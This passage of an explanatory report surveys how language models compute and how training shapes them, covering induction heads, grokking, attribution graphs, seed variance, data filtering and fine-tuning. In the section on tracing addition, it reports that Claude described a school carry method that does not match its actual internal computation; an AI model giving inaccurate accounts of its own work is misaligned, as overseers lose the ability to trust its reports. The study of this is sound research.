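A separate program uses the model's probabilities to draw one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. With the earlier probabilities of 0.6 for "mat", 0.3 for "floor" and 0.1 for "chair", the program might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and output "mat" if it is below 0.6, "floor" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "chair" otherwise. Draws of 0.59 and 0.61 lead to different sentences, because in later runs attention uses different tokens, the units compute different sums and the routers may select different experts. If an answer has 50 places with two reasonable continuations each, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible answers.

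A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The program divides the model's scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1, which Kimi used to evaluate K3, leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and close to zero the program always outputs the most likely token. The output can still branch without a random draw, because a small change to the prompt can change which token is most likely when the top two are close, and every later token then depends on the new one.

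A model's input can include text that the user never sees, such as the working notes that many models write before they answer. In an example from Kimi's model card, the notes list five numbers and the answer gives the first three. When the user asks for the other two, the model can recover them only if the software has passed the notes back with the conversation, because those numbers are recorded nowhere else. Kimi warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if the notes are missing. Two conversations that look identical on the screen can therefore give the model different inputs. Sampled outputs can also differ when the inputs are identical, so testers run the same prompt many times.

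### Do many branches make a model unpredictable?

They need not, and the ten tents can show why. Let Tₙ(x) be the value after n tents, and let the output combine all ten values instead of using only the last:

x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/4² − … − T₁₀(x)/4¹⁰.

This network differs from the original only in its output weights. It has the same 20 units, activation patterns and 1,024 regions, but it computes x² with an error of at most 0.00000024. For inputs of 0.2 and 0.201 it returns 0.0400 and 0.0404, where the original network returned 0.8 and 0.176. Predicting its output doesn't require knowing which region an input is in, because the slopes in neighbouring regions differ by only about 0.002. A network's predictability depends on how much its formulas change from region to region, which a count of regions does not measure.

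According to *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026), neighbouring regions in a ReLU network differ in the state of exactly one unit, and the average region has at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, regardless of width and depth. When one unit out of thousands switches, the others keep their states and most of the formula can stay much the same. In the tent network, a single switch reverses the slope because each tent has only two units and the bend unit has a large weight.

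Branches also share parameters, so training on one changes many others. The same is true of sets of experts, because they share members. No training run could come close to using all 7.2 × 10³³ sets in a layer of Kimi K3, so a new prompt can easily bring together experts that never ran together in training. But each expert is trained on many tokens. *DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports 33 trillion training tokens for that model, which runs 6 of 384 experts per token. If the work was spread evenly, each expert processed about 500 billion tokens. A new combination therefore consists of well-trained experts, which is a reason to expect ordinary behaviour from it but doesn't guarantee it.

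Even with this sharing, a model can behave unexpectedly. Its output can change steeply as the input changes, and it can jump when a different expert is selected or a different sample is drawn. Some regions may contain no training data. Aytekin found several such regions in a small network trained to separate two groups of points, and the network's answers there depended on how it had fitted the data elsewhere.

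Rare exceptions are hard to find by sampling. If a network behaved well on all but one of 1,024 equal pieces of its input space, a hundred random tests would miss the bad piece about 91% of the time. A large model has far more pieces where an exception could occur, and proving that there are none is much harder than running tests.

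## Which computations training builds, and in what order

Researchers study which computations training builds by comparing checkpoints from different moments in training and tracing the calculations inside finished models. They have found that these computations form in a fairly regular order. Language models first learn how common each token is, then which tokens tend to follow one another, and only later computations that work whatever the text contains. The statistics of the training data determine much of this, so someone who knows the data can predict part of what will form.

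### Short patterns come first

The simplest way to predict the next token is to use only how common each token is in the corpus. A better prediction also uses the previous token. Suppose "York" makes up 0.01% of a corpus but 20% of the tokens that follow "New". The natural logarithm of its probability after "New" is −1.6, the sum of −9.2 for its overall frequency and 7.6 for its association with "New". *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies this split to the numbers inside two language models. The frequency part is the easiest to extract from these numbers, and the association part is much harder, especially for longer sequences.

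Behaviour follows the same order. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that early in training, models' predictions came close to single-token frequencies and then to the frequencies of token pairs. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and checkpoints from the start of training. They generated one kind of nonsense text that matched real text only in its token frequencies, and another that also matched its pair frequencies. Pythia's loss on these texts reached a low point between updates 64 and 256, out of 143,000, and did so earlier on the first kind than on the second. The loss then rose until about update 1,000, as the models came to rely on the longer structure of real text. Later it fell again, probably because the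 models could now infer the statistics of the nonsense text from its earlier tokens.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the word probabilities of more than 1,400 model checkpoints with the frequencies of word sequences up to five words long. In transformers and two other architectures, the match with single-word frequencies peaked first, then the match with pairs, and so on for longer sequences. Three variables together (a word's frequency, its frequency after the preceding four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context) explained 86 to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities when the influence of single-word frequency was at its peak. By the end of training this share had fallen, most of all for the largest models, but it was still at least 50%.

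The second figure is more useful for forecasting behaviour. Even a 12-billion-parameter model's probabilities for words in ordinary sentences are half predictable from very simple statistics, and the models kept giving common words too much probability. But the larger models improved on standard benchmarks during the late phase in which the formula got worse, so the simple statistics probably miss much of what people use these models for.

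### Why gradient descent favours this order

One reason is that every position in a batch provides evidence about token frequencies, while a particular five-word sequence provides evidence only where it occurs.

Depth adds a second reason. In the backpropagation example, where one parameter multiplied the result of another, the slope for each parameter was proportional to the value of the other. If both parameters start near zero, both slopes are near zero, so the parameters grow slowly at first and then faster. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows that in simple two-layer networks this early growth is exponential, at a rate equal to the strength of the pattern in the data (a singular value of the correlations between inputs and targets).

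Exponential growth turns modest differences in strength into separate stages of learning. Suppose two patterns have strengths 2 and 1, and the weights for both start at 0.001. After time t, the weights are 0.001 × e²ᵗ and 0.001 × eᵗ. The stronger pattern's weight reaches 1 at time 3.45, when the other is only 0.03. The weaker pattern's weight doesn't reach 1 until time 6.9. In between, the network behaves almost as if the weaker pattern did not exist. The loss falls, levels off and then falls again. It levels off near saddle points, which are settings where all slopes are close to zero although a better setting exists. This tendency to learn simple solutions before complex ones is called simplicity bias.

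Zhang and colleagues' detailed analysis covers simplified networks with small starting weights, and they note that larger starting weights can make learning smooth. In similar theoretical work on transformers, *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) proves that, for a next-token task, solutions that use only part of the relevant sequence are nearly stationary points of the loss. Training therefore slows down near them before reaching the full solution.

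The order also depends on the update rule. Muon, a newer rule used to train DeepSeek-V4, rescales each update to a table of parameters so that its strong and weak directions have equal size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that a simplified version of Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, and so finishes the weaker ones first. The researchers trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which the position of one bright pixel also revealed the digit, then tested them on images where the two disagreed. The network trained with plain gradient descent relied mostly on the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon relied mostly on the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon did better, because the pixel was now the stronger pattern and gradient descent learned it first. Forecasts based on models trained with older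 rules may therefore fail for models trained with Muon, even if the data are the same.

More data can also shift a network from a simple rule to a complex one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting the length of the rule itself. If a complex rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, it gives a shorter total description only after 10,000 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, the networks tested switched rules in the order predicted by this calculation. If large models behave the same way, they will tend to rely on shortcuts for longer on rare topics than on common ones.

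### The induction head

Corpus frequencies don't help a model predict a name it has never seen, but the model can use earlier text in the same passage. An induction head, which is part of the attention step, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Given A B … A, it raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked how induction heads formed in 34 transformers at the AI company Anthropic.

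Suppose that a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. The circuit needs two attention heads (separate copies of the attention calculation) in different layers:

1. In the earlier layer, a head copies information from each token into the next one. The list of numbers for "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" compares "Mrs" with these records. "Dursley" gets a high attention score because its record matches.
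3. The head copies "Dursley" into the prediction and so raises its probability.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so researchers use random tokens to detect induction heads. The steps also produce a typical error. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models with these heads became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter".

In these models, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Olsson and colleagues also measured how much the models benefited from context by subtracting the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th. This benefit rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 over the same period and then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. The change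 caused a visible bump in the overall loss.

Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to test whether induction heads cause the benefit from context. Attention compares the current token with each earlier token's key, which is a list of numbers. In the altered models, each key was a blend of the token's own key and the previous token's, which made the first head unnecessary. One-layer models, which otherwise never form induction heads, gained most of the benefit from context, and deeper models gained it earlier in training than their unaltered versions. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit.

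This is strong evidence for small models. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, and they ran no removal tests on their largest models. Yin and Steinhardt later found that a different kind of head is mainly responsible for a large model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, although some of those heads start out as induction heads.

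### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the number of training tokens at which the heads appear:

tokens ≈ 574,000 × B⁰·⁶³ × C⁰·³⁸,

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 410 million tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore belongs to the training settings of the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the formula gives about 0.9 billion tokens, or some 210 updates. That is an extrapolation, because its batches are larger than any in the study and its learning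 rate was still climbing at that point.

Whether induction heads form depends on the data. None appeared when Aoyama and colleagues selected natural text so that only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated token pair. They also used generated text to vary separately how often a token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. According to their fit, if 1% of tokens are recurrences, the heads form only when the same token follows about 89% of the time, but if half of tokens are recurrences, 20% is enough. These experiments used a small two-layer model, but the results come close to a prediction of a specific computation from measurable properties of the text.

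### Modular addition and grokking

In a few cases, researchers have worked out almost the entire procedure a network learned. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Eight o'clock plus seven hours is three o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training and kept the rest for testing.

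The network fitted its training sums within about 1,400 passes through them, but for thousands more passes it did badly on sums it had not trained on. Its accuracy on these then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The finished network treats numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Their sum is 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is the position of 3. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with the standard identity

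cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and its counterpart for the sine. It then scores every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles, where the numbers go round at different speeds, and adds the scores. Only the correct answer scores 1 on every circle, so its total is the highest. The answer that is off by one scores −0.97, for instance, on a circle where the 113 numbers make 52 turns.

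Measurements inside the network showed that this circuit had been growing gradually throughout the long period of poor test results. The network's test performance rose suddenly when the circuit was nearly complete and training removed the parts that stored individual sums. The usual explanation is weight decay, which penalises large weights. Both solutions fit the training sums, but the trigonometric one does so with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually moves the network towards it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this account correctly predicted that a network could later lose its general solution under certain conditions.

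The result may not carry over to large-scale pretraining. Nanda and colleagues' network trained on fewer than 4,000 sums, repeated thousands of times, with strong weight decay. One exact rule covered every sum. A large language model sees each text a few times at most and cannot memorise its whole corpus first and find the rules afterwards. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown the quantitative results transfer.

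Direct evidence for delayed generalisation is mixed. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer with 10.6 million parameters trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million updates. Its accuracy reached about 98% on problems like those in its training data but stayed at 0% on a held-out kind. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports delayed generalisation in a larger language model that saw most of its data only once. This happened at different times for different groups of data, so an average across the groups would hide it.

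### Tracing an ordinary addition

Researchers can rarely take a large model apart this completely, but they can trace parts of what it does on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method from Anthropic for doing this, called attribution graphs. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

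A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward steps with a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as numbers that end in 6. For one prompt, the researchers record which features are active and hold the model's attention weights fixed. This makes the effect of each feature on later ones linear, as in a ReLU network with a known activation pattern. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a later feature contributes 1 to it. A graph shows the largest contributions, from the prompt to the output. The researchers test the graph by suppressing some of the features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as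 expected.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths that run in parallel. One estimates the answer from the approximate sizes of the two numbers. The other uses only the last digits, with features that work like an entry in an addition table, where 6 and 9 give an answer ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but if the first narrows the answer to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, with a carried 1, which doesn't match the computation in the graph.

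Judging from the graph, if the rough path failed but the last-digit path worked, the answer would be wrong by a multiple of ten.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even in these the graph captures only part of the computation. The second network doesn't reproduce the model perfectly, and because the method holds the attention weights fixed, the graph cannot show why the model attended to one token rather than another.

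### How a circuit changes during training

A graph of this kind describes one prompt in one finished model. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examined models during training, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Finished models choose correctly between the two names almost every time, but early in training, Pythia models did worse than guessing. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy fell to 32% at update 2,000, while its loss on ordinary text fell steadily.

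Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to the order in which two computations form. Some attention heads copy names from the prompt, which favours the name that appears twice. In the finished model, another head counteracts this by lowering the repeated name's score, but at update 2,000 that head gave less than 1% of its attention to the repetition. When they transplanted the head's final parameters into the early checkpoints of three models, the models gained 35 to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

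Half of the circuit was missing at update 2,000, so a developer who tested the model then might have wrongly concluded that training was destroying the ability. A developer who studied only the finished model would not see the dip. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at another, and they propose a common set of tests for claims about circuits.

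### General procedures or rules of thumb?

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from general procedures and how much from large collections of rules of thumb. The answer matters for predicting behaviour because a general procedure should also work on inputs unlike the training data, while a collection of rules may fail on inputs the rules don't cover.

The trigonometric circuit and the induction head are both evidence for general procedures. An experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues shows the benefit of a general procedure more directly. Their network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, and the task was the same mapping of four numbers for every combination. The network trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. With plain gradient descent, it learned one shared mapping and so gave correct results for all 49. With the simplified version of Muon,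 it fitted the same 14 perfectly but failed on the other 35, because it had learned each combination separately.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the units that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, uses for arithmetic, and found no single procedure. Most of the important units respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and raise the scores of all answers that fit. For 226 − 68, a unit for results between 150 and 180 and another for results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and further units would have to separate these. Disabling the units for one pattern lowered accuracy more on problems that fit the pattern than on others. In Pythia, mechanisms of this kind accounted for most of the arithmetic accuracy from early in training.

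Planetary orbits are a more disputed case. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it further to output the forces on the planets. Those forces did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that fit them best differed between samples of solar systems. The researchers concluded that the model had learned rules specific to its prediction task. One objection is that a model can extend an orbit from its shape without calculating any force, so this one may have learned a general procedure other than Newton's.

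These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Claude adds by combining memorised digit sums with rough estimates, and this works even for sums that were not in its training data. Within a limited range, enough overlapping rules can give the same answers as a general procedure. Tests on familiar kinds of input therefore cannot distinguish the two, and the experiment with 49 combinations shows that a low training loss cannot either. Distinguishing them requires testing combinations that were missing from the training data or looking inside the model.

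### Changing the data

Most evidence linking training data to abilities is correlational. Models do better on topics that are common in their training data, but common topics also differ from rare ones in other ways. Comparing models that differ only in their training data gives stronger evidence, but training several models at a realistic scale is expensive.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using different data filters to remove text related to biological weapons. They then tested the models for knowledge that serves as a stand-in for dangerous expertise. The filtered models lacked that knowledge but did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. Even with 300 million tokens of further training on the kind of text that had been removed, they were much harder to teach the knowledge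 than models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training.

This experiment is good evidence that the knowledge came from the removed text. Suppression after training can leave knowledge in place, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning. The experiment does not show which documents mattered, or rule out that a much larger model would infer some of the missing facts from the remaining text. The filtered models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it, as we would expect if the ability to use context comes from patterns, such as repetition, that occur in text on every subject.

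Filtering out whole documents also discards harmless material, since a long article on public health may contain only two dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a harmless test case. According to Barez and colleagues, Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using features from inside a model, then trained efficient classifiers to find similar ones. Token filtering removed the unwanted ability and harmed other abilities less than document filtering did. It also became more effective as model size increased over a hundredfold range. The result ties the ability to particular passages more closely than *Deep Ignorance* does. It is not yet known whether either kind of filtering works as well at the size of today's leading models.

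Borkar and colleagues found that deleting some people's personal details from a training set can make the model memorise more of the details that remain. Changing only the timing of data can also affect what a model learns. Achille and colleagues found that degrading a network's data early in training caused lasting deficits, but the same degradation later did not. Bruijns and colleagues (2026) found that presenting one task mostly before another led the model to build more separate circuits for the two, which made it easier to train the model to refuse just one of them.

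## What changes when the same training is repeated

Two training runs on the same data usually end with nearly the same loss and similar average benchmark scores. The resulting models still give different answers to many individual questions, and the internal parts that produce those answers can differ too. Researchers compare repeated runs to find out how much of a model depends on its data and settings, and how much on chance.

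### How to repeat a run

In the basic experiment, researchers train a model several times and change only the seed, which sets the random starting values and the order of the data. They give every copy the same tests and measure the spread in scores. They can then judge the effect of any other change against that spread. If three runs on one data mix score 54, 55 and 56, a single run on another mix that scores 56 does not show that the other mix is better.

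Forking a training run takes less compute than repeating the whole run. Researchers copy a checkpoint, change one thing in one copy, such as the data order or a single parameter, and train both copies to the end.

Repeating training with the same random seed doesn't guarantee the same model. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In three-digit arithmetic, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 with rounding after each step, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that rerunning a seed did not reproduce a 1-billion-parameter model. They also found that which requests the model refused depended much more on the individual run than on the choice of pretraining data.

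### Similar scores, different answers

For *PolyPythias*, a public set of repeated runs, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained each of five Pythia models nine more times, using a new random seed each time. The models have 14 to 410 million parameters, and there are ten runs per size, including the originals. The seed changed both the starting values and the way the software shuffled documents into batches.

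Models of the same size trained with different seeds had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and they changed at similar points in training. Their scores started to rise around update 1,000, and the amount of information about grammar and meaning that the researchers could extract from them mostly levelled off around update 10,000.

Individual answers agreed much less. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where models choose each option equally often, chance alone gives 25% agreement, and a kappa of 0.5 means 62.5% agreement. Two runs with the same score would then give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

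Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, were outliers whose losses spiked during training and whose final scores were unusually low. Simple statistics of their parameters, such as the variance of the weights, diverged from those of the other runs long before the scores dropped. These differences were of little use as an early warning, because forecasting the final score reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates.

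Average scores are also steady in somewhat larger models. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.56 percentage points across three training seeds, for models with 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters. Results on a single test can vary more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that a short first stage of training on artificial sequences raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with all three seeds. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either harm or benefit.

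*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave an early general account of this problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently elsewhere, like the two small models that fitted context A equally well but disagreed about context B.

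### When runs converge and diverge

Runs don't simply become more alike as they improve. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias runs per size throughout training. They found four phases:

| Updates | Difference between runs | What the models' predictions reflect |
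|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Shrinks sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Grows sharply | The first use of context |
| After 2,000 | Slowly shrinks in larger models | Better use of context, as induction heads form |

The loss fell throughout, even while the runs were becoming less alike. The earlier example, with "mat" at 60%, "floor" at 30% and "chair" at 10%, shows how this can happen. Two models that both start at one third for each token make identical predictions and have a loss of 1.099. If one moves to 75%, 15% and 10%, and the other to 45%, 45% and 10%, their losses fall to 0.97 and 0.95. But the first model now gives "mat" five times the probability of "floor", while the second gives them equal probability.

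After diverging, the runs reconverged most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the finished models differed more than they had before any training. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest differed about as much at the end of training as at the start.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimated how quickly disagreement falls as models get larger. It compared runs that differed only in their seed, along with some pairs of similar models, and found that disagreement was proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20. Making a model ten times as large therefore reduces disagreement by only 17 to 37%. The error common to all runs fell faster, so disagreement made up a growing share of the error that a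 better model could avoid.

The random starting values also affect the text a model writes. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell apart the outputs of models trained on identical data but with different starting values, although this became harder as training went on. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that the starting values make a model prefer certain tokens, and that weak traces of these preferences can be detected at any later point in training.

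Some errors, however, recur in every run. Dahiya and Blondin looked for the early dip in accuracy, when a model prefers the repeated name ("John gave a drink to John"), in nine further 160-million-parameter runs from PolyPythias. These runs varied the starting values, the data order or both. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine, and the lowest points averaged 27.7%. Someone who had seen these runs could confidently predict the same dip in another such run. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence that a behaviour comes from the data and the design, but not that the behaviour is correct.

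### Forked runs

Forking, which means training copies from the same checkpoint with their data in different random orders, shows when in training chance has the most influence. The method became established with image-recognition networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) compared pairs of finished copies by measuring the error along a straight line between their parameters. A rise in error in the middle is called a barrier. Copies forked at the start of training had a barrier between them, but copies forked after 3% of training for one network, or 20% for a larger one, did not.

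Two networks can have a barrier between them even if they compute the same function. Swapping the ramp and bend units of the tent function, along with all their parameters, leaves the output unchanged. But averaging the original parameters with the swapped ones gives two identical units, each computing ReLU(x − 0.25) with an output weight of −1. For an input of 0.5, both versions of the tent return 1, while the network with the averaged parameters returns −0.5.

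Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the effect of a single small change:

1. Choose the starting parameters of a network.
2. Train it up to a chosen moment.
3. Make two copies and alter one of them slightly.
4. Train both to the end on exactly the same batches in the same order.
5. Measure the barrier and other differences between the finished copies.

In a small image network, altering one weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, changes had to be about a tenth as large as the network's starting weights to produce any barrier. The researchers also tried to match up the units of the two copies, in case they were the same network with its units in a different order. This did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies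 had learned different functions.

Pretrained networks were generally far more stable under further training, but longer pretraining did not always make them more stable. On two of five language tasks, the version of the language model BERT that was pretrained longest had the largest barriers. An OLMo model trained on mathematics problems also became less stable with longer pretraining in some cases.

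Copies of a language model continue to differ even when they fork late. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues forked small models at four points, gave the copies the remaining data in different orders, and compared them with fully independent runs. Forking reduced the disagreement by a share of about

0.857 × f⁰·⁴⁴⁵,

where f is the fraction of training completed before the fork. A fork at 0.5% of training reduces disagreement by 8%, one at 12.5% by 34% and one at the halfway point by 63%. The formula can't hold at the very end, where it would leave 14% of the disagreement between copies that never trained apart.

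The formula implies that 58% of the disagreement still remains at 20% of training, although forked image networks no longer had barriers between them by then. The two kinds of network aren't directly comparable, but Kwok and colleagues also found internal differences between copies with no barrier. Such copies may have similar average losses but respond differently to particular inputs.

Differences between models can also stay hidden until later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes branches of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that differed only in the data used at the end of pretraining. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the branches showed similar refusal behaviour after the same fine-tuning, but differed after a further stage of identical training.

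### Do the same parts form each time?

Models trained the same way can behave similarly but differ internally. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained each of 26 small transformer designs up to 50 times. They matched each attention head with the head in the same layer of another trained copy of the design whose attention weights were most similar on the same prompts, and counted a head as more stable the closer the match. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models and on longer prompts. In the deeper layers, unstable heads tended to be more important to how the model worked than stable heads in the same layer.

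The lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer varied less between training runs than the heads did. Weight decay also made the heads more consistent, but Kwok and colleagues found that it made their image networks less stable. These studies measured different properties in different networks, so a setting that makes one property repeatable may not do the same for another.

Some apparent differences between runs arise because the models arrange the same information differently. Suppose one model represents past tense as (1, 0) and plural as (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The second arrangement is the first rotated by 90 degrees. A tool that reads past tense from the first number works on the first model but fails on the second, even though both contain the same two features.

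*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine runs of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A feature-finding tool trained on one run reconstructed another run's internal numbers worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation, calculated from one batch of text, the tool did almost as well as on the run it was trained on. Comparing the tools' lists of features did not reveal the problem, because 98% of the features appeared to match.

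The tools used to find features add randomness of their own. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reran one with a new seed and matched 91.8% of the features in a set of 512, but only 54.5% in a set of 32,768. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a set of 15 features had an average match of 93%, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large sets. A feature that disappears in a second analysis may therefore still be in the model.

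### What to do with a single model

Few people can afford to repeat a large training run. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used ten models with 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 GPU hours to train, according to Chang and colleagues. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 again would cost roughly $2.75 million.

Test results from one finished model hold for that model, even if another seed would have produced different ones. They are weaker evidence about the training recipe, because the seed could account for a difference of half a point in an average score, or a much larger difference on a single test. A circuit published for one run is a hypothesis to check in any other, since the attention head with the same layer and number may do something else.

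Repeating only part of a training run can show which results are fragile. A developer can train a second branch from a saved halfway checkpoint for half the price of a new run. By Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' formula, the two branches should disagree about 37% as much as independent runs do, so dividing their measured disagreement by 0.37 gives a rough estimate of the disagreement between independent runs.

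Repeating only the fine-tuning takes even less compute. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed. The results overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. All three models wrote their working notes entirely in Greek, as intended, with average lengths between 132 and 152 words. But the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. One run would have been enough to predict the language of the notes, but not how often the model would leave out the answer line.

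Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the current leading ones. PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters and the study of attention heads at 124 million, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. If disagreement kept falling with size at the measured rates, a model as large as Kimi K3 would still have 17 to 49% of the disagreement found at 410 million parameters. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes measured, and it does not show whether the same internal parts would form.

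## Further training on chosen answers and rewards

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, because lists of questions also occur on the web. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training the same parameters further on much less data. In fine-tuning, people or other models write the answers that the model learns to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scoring program determines which become more likely. The model produces this training data during the run, so nobody can read it beforehand to predict the result.

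### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, usually counted only over the tokens of the answer. Suppose the pretrained model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.3 and "chair" 0.1, and a developer wants "chair". The slopes are again the prediction minus the target, or 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9. One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31.

A single example has tripled the probability of "chair". The slope for the chosen token is steepest when the model gives it almost no probability, so fine-tuning can teach answers that the model would almost never have produced. But the developer has to supply those answers.

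### One reinforcement-learning update, worked through

Many open projects use versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it computes a weight for each answer. An update has four steps:

1. The model writes several different answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer. In mathematics it can compare the result with a reference, and in programming it can run tests.
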